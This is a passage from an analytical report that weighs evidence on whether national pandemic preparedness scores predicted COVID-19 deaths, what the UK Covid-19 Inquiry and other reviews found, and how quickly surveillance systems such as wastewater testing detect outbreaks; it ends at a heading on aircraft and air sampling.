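In 2024, Dieleman, Hulland and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the *Lancet* study, published a critique titled *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income*. Ledesma and colleagues had included income in their model and maintained that preparedness helped countries at any income level, but including income doesn't guarantee that the model properly accounts for its effects.

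Income per person varies widely between countries. An extra $1,000 would double it in a country where it is $1,000, but raise it by less than 2% where it is $60,000. A model that uses income in dollars treats these increases as equal, so it will fit badly if deaths fall steeply as poor countries get richer and then level off. It can then attribute some of the effect of wealth to the GHS Index, which rises with wealth. The usual remedy is to use the logarithm of income, which treats each doubling as an equal increase.

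Boyd and colleagues made this change in a study published in *BMJ Open* in December 2025. They also controlled for government corruption, analysed islands separately, and used the 2019 scores so that governments' actions during the pandemic could not affect them. Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe the study in *The Global Health Security Index*, a briefing for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre.

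Age-standardised excess mortality averaged 59 per 100,000 on 47 islands, compared with 193 per 100,000 in 142 other places, and on the islands it had no meaningful relationship with the index. Many islands with low scores kept the virus out by closing their borders. Earlier studies that analysed all countries together therefore included a group that scored poorly but did well for a reason the index barely measures. Ledesma and colleagues credit leadership and coordination for the low mortality of New Zealand, Australia and Iceland, but all three are islands, which may also help explain it.

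Outside the islands, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths. A country with excess mortality of 100 per 100,000 would be expected to have 26.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 if its score were 10 points higher. The size of the reduction depends on the starting level because the model uses the cube root of mortality, which keeps a few very high values from dominating. For a country starting at 200 per 100,000, the same increase in score would correspond to about 43 fewer deaths per 100,000, a larger number but a smaller proportion. The model explained 48% of the variation among 128 non-island jurisdictions, but that figure includes the contributions of income and corruption.

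This is the best evidence so far that the scores predict something beyond wealth. Boyd's *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a summary of a talk on this research, includes the heading "Pandemic preparedness saves lives", which is a stronger claim than the study can support. The new analysis handles income better than earlier work, but it doesn't settle the dispute over deaths in countries with poor records, because its death figures again come from the Global Burden of Disease project, which IHME coordinates.

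*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided that dispute by including only countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. This left 59 countries, most of them relatively rich. The study measured each year's excess mortality against the trend in 2015 to 2019. Across all 59 countries, higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Modelled deaths alone therefore do not explain the association in the other studies.

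When Jang and colleagues divided the countries into the International Monetary Fund's two groups, advanced economies and emerging markets, they found no significant relationship between scores and excess deaths within either group in most years. The advanced economies had higher scores (57.9 on average, against 47.4) and fewer excess deaths in the first two years, and this difference between the groups accounted for most of the overall relationship. Scores therefore help predict which countries lost fewer people mostly because they indicate which countries are richer, and they are much less useful for comparing two rich countries.

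Splitting a sample of 59 countries makes a real effect harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result within each group doesn't prove that the scores are irrelevant there. Jang and colleagues' sample also excludes most poor countries, where a first working laboratory might help more than another one does in a country that already has several. Boyd and colleagues included more countries and adjusted for income more finely, but their death data were less reliable. The two results are compatible if preparedness has a modest independent effect that a small sample can't separate from the effect of wealth.

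### Plans, drills and general capacity

The overall score combines very different things, some of which are much more closely related to deaths than others. The table gives some of Ledesma and colleagues' results. The second column shows the simple correlation with the CMR, and the third shows how much the CMR changes for each 5 points on that part of the index, after allowing for income.

| Part of the index | Correlation with CMR | Change in CMR per 5 points | p-value of that change |
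|---|---|---|---|
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 | −0.30 | <0.0001 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | −0.21 | <0.0001 |
| Socio-economic resilience | −0.51 | −0.23 | <0.0001 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 | −0.10 | 0.034 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.035 |
| Case investigation and contact tracing | −0.18 | −0.09 | 0.012 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.082 |
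| Epidemiology workforce | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.0095 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

Measures of government and society rank highest, and measures of specialised outbreak response mostly rank lowest. Every measure that passed the strict threshold after adjustment for income belongs to the risk environment category, except cross-border agreements on health emergencies. Boyd and colleagues' island study also found the strongest relationship in that category. In Jang and colleagues' analysis of 2021, only the risk environment and early detection were significant when the model included all six categories.

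It is doubtful whether the risk environment category should count as pandemic preparedness. The JEE has no equivalent. Boyd, Wilson and Nelson found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the risk environment and GDP per capita, so ranking countries by one is almost the same as ranking them by the other. If the part of the GHS score that predicts deaths mostly measures wealth and good governance, someone who argues that a country is safe because of its high score may be crediting its plans and laboratories with protection that comes from wealth and governance.

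The lack of a clear link between drills and COVID-19 deaths is only weak evidence against drills, because the index measures them crudely. It scores countries 0, 50 or 100 for exercising their plans, and in 2019 nearly three-quarters of the countries in Rose and colleagues' study scored 0. These scores can't distinguish a serious exercise from a token one, and they would correlate weakly with deaths even if drills worked. Ledesma and colleagues' estimate for drills, −0.11 per 5 points, is about the same size as their estimate for hospital capacity, but its interval runs from −0.29 to 0.06. Rose and colleagues found that countries that had exercised their plans had slightly more excess deaths in the first 100 days, which they attributed to the coarse scoring. The safest conclusion is that nobody has tested the value of drills in this way.

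The same problem affects written plans. Researchers score the index from public documents, so they can confirm that a plan exists but often can't tell whether anyone has the staff or authority to carry it out. The official reviews of COVID-19 are a better source on that question because they examined what governments did with their plans.

### Trust or state capacity?

Researchers also disagree about which general qualities of a country matter. The economists Robert Tucker Omberg and Alex Tabarrok found in *Is it possible to prepare for a pandemic?* (2022) that almost no form of preparedness in the GHS Index had reduced or shortened the pandemic. General state capacity, meaning a government's ability to get things done, was one of the few things that seemed to help. They did not think a lack of trust explained the United States' poor performance.

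This is nearly the reverse of what the *Lancet* study found. In that study, trust mattered, and neither government effectiveness nor state fragility had a significant association with infections or the infection-fatality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues' results are closer to Omberg and Tabarrok's, since government effectiveness had one of the strongest relationships in their analysis. They found no association for trust in medical advice after adjusting for income, although public confidence in government had a modest one.

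Rose and colleagues found some evidence for both explanations. They used *The Economist*'s estimates to track excess mortality for 500 days after each country's first case. Each extra point on a 100-point scale of freedom from perceived corruption was associated with 1.9 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days and 3.7 fewer after 500. Social cohesion was also consistently associated with lower excess mortality. Corruption affects both how well a state works and how much people trust it, so the corruption result doesn't show which explanation is right.

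The results may conflict partly because Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income before they tested government effectiveness. Rich countries usually have effective governments, so this step would have removed much of what effectiveness could explain. Trust between people is less closely tied to income in many places, so adjusting for income may have removed less of its effect. Neither result alone is a sound basis for policy. Trust and government effectiveness may not be separate in practice, because people have more reason to follow public health advice from a government that is competent and honest.

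The United States, the example people usually bring up, had the highest GHS score of any country, yet 40 of the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' study had a lower CMR. Its risk environment ranked 30th in the same group. Ledesma and colleagues point to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. One country can't refute an average relationship, but this example shows that a government can have a lot of capacity and fail to use it.

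### What these comparisons can show about cause

None of these studies can show that raising a country's score would save lives, because countries weren't assigned their level of preparedness at random. Rich, stable and well-governed countries build more laboratories, and they would probably have lost fewer people, given the ages of their populations, even without those laboratories. Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that have been measured well, and the history of this dispute gives little confidence that all the relevant factors have been.

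Controlling for the quality of government can also remove some of the effect of a country's health agencies, if those agencies are part of what makes its government effective. Researchers will overestimate the benefit of preparedness if they use too few controls and underestimate it if they use too many, and they can't tell from the data which controls to include.

*Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025) compared how outcomes changed over time in higher-scoring and lower-scoring countries, using data from 191 countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out fixed differences between countries, such as geography. Childhood vaccination rates fell in many countries during the pandemic, and according to Boyd and colleagues' summary, higher GHS scores helped to prevent this decline. This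 is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a single comparison of death rates, but it concerns routine health services rather than COVID-19 deaths.

Comparisons between countries also miss benefits that cross borders, which Omberg and Tabarrok suggested as one possible reason for their result. If one country's investment in vaccine research leads to a vaccine used everywhere, deaths fall in every country and the differences between countries hardly change. Correlating deaths with national scores would then miss the benefit, even if the vaccine saved millions of lives. The same is true when a laboratory shares the first genetic sequence of a new virus. Such studies could therefore understate the global benefit of preparedness, even while overstating how much a high score helps the country that has it.

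Preparedness may also have mattered more early in the pandemic than later. In Rose and colleagues' study, countries that had dealt with SARS or MERS, another coronavirus disease, had significantly fewer excess deaths after 100 and 300 days, but this advantage had almost disappeared by day 500. The researchers think other countries caught up by learning during the pandemic. A two-year death total would partly hide this early advantage, which would matter more in an outbreak that did most of its harm in the first months.

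On balance, the early claim that countries rated as better prepared did worse was an error caused by bad data. The scores helped predict which countries would lose fewer people, but mostly, it seems, because they reflect wealth and the quality of government. Any separate effect of the plans, laboratories and drills is probably smaller and certainly less well established.

### From COVID-19 to an engineered pathogen

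Even a proven effect on COVID-19 deaths would be evidence about only one virus. Rose and colleagues advise caution in applying their findings to other pathogens or to deliberate threats. They chose the 12 indicators in their model because those fitted COVID-19 deaths best, and they say that researchers would have to choose the relevant parts of the index again for each kind of event.

Some of these relationships are more likely than others to hold in a different pandemic. Adjusting for age reversed the correlation in Ledesma and colleagues' study because COVID-19 was especially dangerous to old people. A disease that was equally severe at all ages would put younger and poorer countries at more risk than COVID-19 did, and the pattern across countries could look different. A competent government and a cooperative public should help in almost any epidemic. Boyd, Wilson and Nelson's finding for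 communicable diseases before 2020 gives this some support, since those diseases include tuberculosis, HIV and meningitis, which have little in common with COVID-19 or with one another. But they are familiar diseases, and most of them kill more people in poor countries for reasons unrelated to emergency response.

COVID-19 deaths can't test the parts of the index that concern deliberate misuse. These include laboratory security, checks on staff with access to dangerous organisms, oversight of risky research, and rules that make suppliers of genetic material screen their customers. In Ledesma and colleagues' results, the indicator for oversight of risky research had no significant relationship with the CMR. There was no reason to expect one, because such measures act before an outbreak begins. Whether the overall score predicts COVID-19 deaths is therefore not evidence for or against these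 parts of the index.

Suppose that the most favourable result, the relationship Boyd and colleagues found outside the islands, is entirely causal and would apply unchanged to an AI-enabled outbreak. Suppose also, as in the earlier example, that AI triples the probability of an attack, so deaths per attack would have to fall by two-thirds to keep the expected harm the same. A country facing 100 deaths per 100,000 would then need to score about 31 points above its existing level. For comparison, the average high-income country scored 33 points higher than the average country in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021.

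## What did the official reviews of COVID-19 find, and has it been put right?

Official reviews can show whether a government could carry out its plans, because their investigators can read internal papers and question the people in charge. The most extensive is the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry led by Baroness Heather Hallett, a retired judge. Its *Inquiry Module Reports* page lists its findings by subject, beginning with preparedness in July 2024. The United Kingdom is a good test of the assumption that prepared countries are protected, because the 2019 GHS Index ranked it second in the world.

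The reviews describe failures of capacity, authority and decision, which need different remedies. A failure of capacity is a shortage of something needed for the response, such as laboratories, trained staff or protective equipment, and money can fix it. A failure of authority means that nobody clearly has the power to act, or that a rule stops the people who could. Legislation can clarify who is in charge. A failure of decision occurs when people have the means and the power but act too late or choose badly, so it can still happen after a government has fixed the other two.

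### A plan for influenza

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza. The government assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it planned mainly to treat the sick and keep services running. That was defensible for influenza, for which doctors already had antiviral drugs and manufacturers knew how to make vaccines. But it left the government without developed plans for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown.

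The influenza plans did have some value. Officials had already drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which gave them a starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. According to the UK government (2026), the draft lacked some of the powers needed for COVID-19, but having it ready saved time. A plan for the wrong disease is usually better than no plan, as long as people notice early that the disease is different.

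The government had also received warnings. Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, tested the national response to a severe influenza pandemic. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that the country's plans and capability could not cope with the extreme demands of such a pandemic. The government had yet to implement many of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived, partly because it had moved planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in 2016, simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that would have been more useful in 2020.

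These exercises help explain why drills had no clear relationship with deaths in the studies of preparedness scores. Cygnus revealed serious weaknesses more than three years before they mattered, but that could not protect anyone until somebody corrected them. It also could not expose the assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, because the organisers had built the exercise around it.

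In its reply to the Module 1 report, the UK government accepted that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been".

### A test without enough laboratories

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its seventh report, *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, on 19 November 2026. According to the summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that the country had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely, and that by March it had temporarily stopped widespread testing in the community. Policymakers then had little information about how fast the virus was spreading or what symptoms it caused, during the months when that information was most valuable.

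This was mainly a failure of capacity, but it led to poor decisions. People take days to become seriously ill, so the number of patients in hospital reflects infections from some time earlier. If infections are doubling every few days, ministers who can see only those patients will think the outbreak is several times smaller than it is.

Testing slows an epidemic only if infected people and their contacts then stay away from others, so more laboratories would not have solved the whole problem. The Inquiry found that people asked to isolate had too little financial and practical support. The contact-tracing apps, available from September 2020, were hard to use for people without good digital access.

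In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), the Association of Directors of Public Health, which represents local officials, welcomed the Inquiry's call for a single UK-wide system, but asked for defined local roles and for data down to postcode level. Its members had struggled to get real-time data during the pandemic. Even when a national laboratory network produces hundreds of thousands of results a day, local teams need the results for their own area to trace an outbreak there.

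### South Korea and the United States

The United States and South Korea both confirmed their first case on 20 January 2020 and authorised their first test for emergency use on 4 February. By mid-February, South Korean laboratories could process several thousand samples a day, while American laboratories were processing a few hundred at most.

South Korea's advantage came largely from its response to an earlier failure. A MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people there and killed 38, and a shortage of approved tests slowed the response. The government then changed the law so it could authorise tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, health officials rehearsed their response to an unknown pneumonia arriving from China and worked on a method for detecting new coronaviruses. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only a handful of confirmed cases, they met test manufacturers and promised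 fast approval. Private laboratories were using the resulting kits less than two weeks later.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and sent it to state and local public health laboratories in early February. Many of them found that the kit gave a positive signal in samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later traced the fault to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. Most of the laboratories had to wait for a fix, and meanwhile sent samples to CDC in Atlanta.

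Hospitals and universities had the equipment and skill to make their own tests. But after a public health emergency was declared on 31 January, they needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using them. This rule was intended to keep bad tests out of use, but for most of February it left the country dependent on one test that didn't work properly. The FDA relaxed the requirement on 29 February.

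The delay reflected failures of capacity (the faulty kit), authority (the restriction on other laboratories) and decision (officials could have changed the rule sooner). The United States had more laboratories and scientists than South Korea, so anyone comparing their resources in 2019 would have wrongly expected the United States to do better.

A comparison of two countries can't establish a general rule, and South Korea is much smaller than the United States, has a more centralised health administration, and had a recent coronavirus outbreak to learn from. But the comparison is unusually informative about testing, because the starting dates were the same and the causes of the American delay are well documented. It also provides some evidence that drills help, which the statistical studies could not. South Korea's exercise closely resembled the real event and took place only weeks before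 it, and the officials who took part were able to use what they had learned.

### The lost month

The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers political decisions and describes February 2020 as a lost month. WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January, and the United Kingdom confirmed its first cases the next day. But Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of COBR, the government's crisis committee, until 2 March. Advisory restrictions followed on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

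The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". None of them appreciated how serious or urgent the threat was, partly because the Department of Health and Social Care had given misleading assurances about its readiness and people in government widely believed that the country was well prepared. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

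A reputation for preparedness can make a country less safe if it leaves ministers less worried than they should be. The Inquiry did not measure how much delay this caused, and ministers might have hesitated anyway. But if the government had known how little testing it could do, it would have had a strong reason to start earlier.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the finding that government scientists underestimated the speed of spread and at first advised against early restrictions. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, rejected the report as "rewriting history" and said that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing". If he is right, more of the fault lies with the advice and less with the politicians. The response began too late on either account, but the remedy would differ.

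The autumn of 2020 is stronger evidence of poor decision-making. Lack of information can excuse some of the delay in February, but much less of it in October, when the government had far more testing, legal powers it had already used, and several months' experience of the virus. Yet BBC News reports that Johnson repeatedly changed his mind about tougher restrictions, and that England's second lockdown began only in November, after the government had lost control of the spread. The Inquiry called repeating the spring's mistakes "inexcusable".

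### What the 23,000 deaths mean

The Inquiry's best-known figure is that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by about 23,000. Knock and colleagues (2021) produced this estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* by fitting a simulated epidemic to data from England and then changing the date of the lockdown.

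| Timing of the first lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The 23,000 figure is the difference between the first two rows. If the actual toll is treated as fixed, the interval for deaths avoided is about 10,200 to 32,700. The model's interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it assumes the model's structure is correct.

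A single week has a large effect because infections grow exponentially. If they double every 5 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(7/5), or about 2.6, in a week. In the model, deaths rise by a factor of 1.9 from the first row to the second, and 2.7 from the second to the third. If a faster pathogen's infections doubled every 3 days, a week's delay would multiply them by about 5.

The Inquiry presented the estimate too confidently. Its executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, objected to that word in a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It also pointed out a more substantial problem, that the summary attributed the whole effect to the mandatory lockdown. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, confirmed that the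 model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, conceding that "established" was too definitive. Connah argued that the clarification about voluntary measures "does not change the position", because Hallett had based the conclusion on all the evidence and the main report described the figure as an estimate. That is a fair defence of the conclusion that the government should have acted earlier, but a less convincing defence of the number, because a model that moves two sets of measures can't show the effect of moving only one.

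*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also moved voluntary and mandatory measures earlier together, this time explicitly. In its model, acting a week earlier reduced confirmed cases by 74% and total deaths in England by about 34,000 by 1 June, and cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. In both models, an earlier response would have saved many lives, but both assume that the measures would have worked equally well a week sooner. People who had not yet seen reports of full hospitals might have been slower to comply.

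Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, academics at Oxford, have also criticised the estimate, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) offers a broader statistical critique, questioning whether full stay-at-home lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection. Simon Wood had argued earlier that infections in the United Kingdom were probably already falling before the lockdown of 23 March. If so, the milder measures of the previous week had done much to reverse the wave, and introducing them earlier might have been enough. The Inquiry itself accepts that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

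Wood and colleagues also argue that the response cost too much. They assume that restrictions could have saved at most 300,000 lives, with ten years of life gained for each. Dividing a cost of £1 trillion by those 3 million years gives about £333,000 per year of life, more than ten times the £30,000 that the health service usually accepts for a new medicine. The calculation attributes all the extra borrowing and lost output to the restrictions, although they acknowledge that some of the damage would have occurred under any response. Even if they are right about the cost, that is an argument for preparing to contain outbreaks early, when a government may be able to avoid long restrictions.

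The figure of 23,000 also covers only the first wave. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. Nobody can say with much confidence how an earlier lockdown would have changed the United Kingdom's total of about 227,000 deaths.

### The same problems elsewhere

WHO's member states asked for an international review in 2020. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, published *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* in May 2021. The panel, too, called February 2020 a lost month. It thought WHO could have declared an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before it did, but was more critical of the period after the declaration, when most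 governments waited to see how the virus would spread instead of trying to contain it.

The panel treated the warning and the response as separate problems. It said WHO needed the authority to investigate outbreaks and publish information without waiting for a government's permission. But it also found that countries that had been warned, and had laboratories, staff and money, still did too little. Existing measures of preparedness had not predicted how well countries performed, the panel observed, and had given too little weight to leadership and trust.

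Australia had far fewer deaths than most countries in the first two years, but its government's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Report* (2024) still concluded that the country had not been adequately prepared. The national plan was for influenza there too, and officials had no detailed plan for closing the international border, which became one of the country's most important measures. Early decisions and being an island made up for these gaps. The report also warned that trust had fallen and that the public might not accept many of the same measures again.

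### What the United Kingdom has repaired

The clearest progress is in deciding who does what. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) "broadly agrees" with the Inquiry's recommendations. The government revised its crisis manual, the Amber Book, in April 2025. In a long emergency, COBR would now hand over to a taskforce in the Cabinet Office, with one Cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. Officials have drafted operating plans for a pandemic taskforce, and scientific advisers from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to the main advisory group from the start.

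The response is less firm on emergency powers. The Inquiry wanted emergency regulations that ministers make without Parliament's prior approval to expire after a set period, typically two months. The Cabinet Office said that expiry clauses can be useful but that governments should decide case by case whether to include them. It will complete a review of the main emergency-powers law by March 2027.

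In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. The UK's four governments have agreed to prepare for five routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and by insects or other animals that carry disease. *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) also recognises that technological advances and geopolitical tensions increase the risk of pandemics with an unnatural origin. Planning by route makes sense for an unfamiliar pathogen because people can choose many protective measures once they know how it spreads, even if they know little else about it.

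The strategy sets out work until 2030, and the UK government states that it is not a plan for responding to a pandemic. It has about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. The health service had a draft plan for a respiratory pandemic in time for the 2025 national exercise, but work to adapt it to the other four routes of transmission was due to begin only in 2026. A draft law covering all types of pandemic is due by March 2027. A new biosecurity centre in Essex should be fully open by 2038.

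Testing is still among the unfinished work. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* says the UK Health Security Agency "will build" services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and that stocks of laboratory chemicals will grow. So part of the replacement was still only promised more than six years after the country stopped community testing for lack of capacity. It is too soon to judge how the government has carried out Module 7's nine recommendations.

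The government tested its new arrangements in September and October 2025 in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise the UK has held, with thousands of participants from every region. The organisers deliberately chose a scenario that differed from earlier pandemics. In its early findings, the government says that decision-making roles and guidance need to be clearer, particularly for local bodies, and that decisions about who receives protective equipment need better coordination. It also says that the earlier work on legal powers was valuable. The government promised the full report by winter 2026.

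Roles were still unclear after five years of reviews, which is worrying, although exercises are meant to find such problems. Cygnus suggests that the more important evidence will be what officials have changed a year or two after the report. The Cabinet Office now tracks its commitments on a public dashboard, available through its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page, which at least makes them harder to forget.

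Hospitals and care homes may be where the least has been put right. The Inquiry published its third report, on health care, in March 2026, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026) followed in September. Healthcare Management's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry report recounts 'devastating' impact on healthcare staff and patients* quotes a reaction that many of the health service's problems from 2019 persist and some are more severe. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026), on adult social care, appeared only in October. A better crisis committee can act sooner, but it can't quickly provide spare beds or nurses in a service that is already full.

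In November, the National Resilience Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, reported in *Are we ready?* (2026) that the government "appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". It found dozens of plans, frameworks and committees that don't connect with one another. The committee reviewed emergencies of every kind, including cyberattacks and war, so its verdict is not specifically about pandemics. But it did cite a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, that AI is "supercharging" risks including the development of biological weapons.

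### International rules and American capacity

Since COVID-19, governments have strengthened the International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to WHO. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 create a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency, and require each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations. The new alarm addresses part of the Independent Panel's criticism, but WHO still can't compel a government to act when the alarm is raised. The United States rejected the amendments.

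Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would make some of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted an annex that sets out the details. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex in time for the May 2026 Assembly but haven't, so the agreement is not yet in force. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive products made with the samples they provide, but countries with large drug industries have been reluctant to place binding obligations on their companies.

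The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump gave notice. It had been one of the organisation's largest funders, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. American scientists can still exchange information with colleagues abroad, but their country no longer belongs to the body that most countries notify first of an outbreak. The UK government expects international cooperation to become harder, and says the full effects of cuts in donor funding are still emerging.

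The United States has also reduced its own capacity. After COVID-19, Congress created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy and correct a failure of authority. The Trump administration left it with almost no staff during 2025. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, including about 2,400 job losses at CDC, although the agency later reinstated several hundred people. Some of those posts had little to do with epidemics, so the totals overstate the loss to preparedness. But experienced staff are hard to replace quickly, because new employees have not worked through an outbreak or met the state officials they will deal with during one.

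The GHS scores from 2021 reflect neither these cuts nor the repairs in the United Kingdom.

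## How soon would existing surveillance notice a new outbreak?

An outbreak can spread for weeks before anyone with the power to respond knows about it. In their August 2026 report, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this delay the detection interval and consider it the most critical and worst-funded part of American biodefence. Its length depends on which system picks up the outbreak, because each collects something different and loses time at a different step.

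| System | What goes in | What comes out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and laboratories | Samples from patients | Confirmed cases of listed diseases | The time people take to fall ill, seek care and get a result |
| Emergency-department data | Records of symptoms | Unusual rises in an illness | Almost none for the data, but many people must already be sick |
| Wastewater testing | Sewage from a whole community | The level of a chosen pathogen | As little as 24 hours after sampling |
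| Traveller sampling | Wastewater from aircraft | Pathogens that passengers are carrying | Transport and laboratory time |
| Air sampling (BioWatch) | Air drawn through filters | The presence of selected agents | 12 to 36 hours after capture |
| International reporting | A government's assessment | A notice to WHO | 24 hours after the assessment |

The delays in the last column aren't directly comparable because they're measured from different moments. BioWatch's delay starts when a collector captures an organism, possibly before anyone is ill. The delay for international reporting starts only once a government has assessed an outbreak, which may be weeks old by then.

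### Patients and hospitals

Laboratories must tell the health authorities when a test confirms a disease on the official list. This works well for diseases that laboratories already test for. Discovering an unfamiliar disease may depend on a doctor noticing that several patients don't fit any usual diagnosis and knowing whom to call.

American hospitals also send emergency-department records to a national programme that looks for unusual rises in symptoms such as fever and cough. In 2020, about 4,000 facilities in 47 states and Washington, D.C. sent data in real time. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that this system missed the start of COVID-19 because the early cases did not stand out during a normal influenza season.

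*Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* (Jorden, Rudman et al., 2020) examined records from 14 counties where the virus spread early and found no substantial increase in visits for COVID-like illness before 28 February. It concluded that there were still too few cases for the surveillance system to detect. The influenza season may also have hidden some cases, but the system would probably not have raised an alarm much sooner at another time of year.

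### Wastewater

Many people with COVID-19 shed the virus in their stool before they have symptoms, so it can appear in sewage before they visit a doctor. Laboratories usually look for it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. In a project at eight treatment plants in northern California, staff took samples daily and posted results online within 24 hours. *High-Frequency, High-Throughput Quantification of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in Wastewater Settled Solids* estimates that the method could detect the virus once there was about 1 new case per 100,000 people.

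Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that wastewater gives warning four to seven days before a surge in clinical cases. They cite a study of New Haven, Connecticut, in the spring of 2020, but its results were different. That study, *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics* (2020), found that the wastewater signal was only 0 to 2 days ahead of positive tests counted by the day of the swab. A Johns Hopkins University summary of the study gives a lead of 1 to 4 days over hospital admissions and 6 to 8 days over positive tests counted by the day they were reported. Most of the 6-to-8-day lead therefore came from delays in reporting test results, and same-day results would have nearly eliminated it.

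Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Making Waves*, collected eight published estimates of the lead time of wastewater testing. Most were between 2 and 8 days, but one study found no lead at some plants and another found a lead of 14 days. The three researchers concluded that wastewater has no single lead time, because the lead depends on how early people shed the virus, how readily they seek tests and how fast laboratories work. All of them worked for Biobot Analytics, a wastewater testing company, and would have had a commercial reason to prefer a simpler and more impressive number.

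Later results fit their argument. *SARS-CoV-2 surveillance in US wastewater* (Schenk, Rauch and colleagues, 2024) used data from 189 American treatment plants and found that viral signals in wastewater preceded hospital admissions by 2 to 12 days. The review *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reports that wastewater signals in the Canadian cities of Ottawa and Hamilton preceded new diagnoses by 5 to 10 days before mass vaccination, but not afterwards.

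Four to seven days is therefore a reasonable figure for a place with slow or limited testing, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Researchers usually estimate these lead times during an epidemic of a virus they already know how to test for, by shifting one curve along another until the two match best, so the figure doesn't measure how much sooner a new disease would be discovered. For first detection, Olesen and colleagues estimate that the lead could be at least 1 to 6 days if nobody is actively looking for cases, and close to zero if everyone is tested daily.

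Fewer than half of Americans live in areas covered by the national wastewater surveillance system. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give the share as 47% in one passage and 42% in another. The 47% figure refers to what the government built between 2021 and 2024, and the 42% figure comes from a CDC page updated in July 2026. Coverage may have shrunk, or the two sources may count it differently.

### Aircraft and city air

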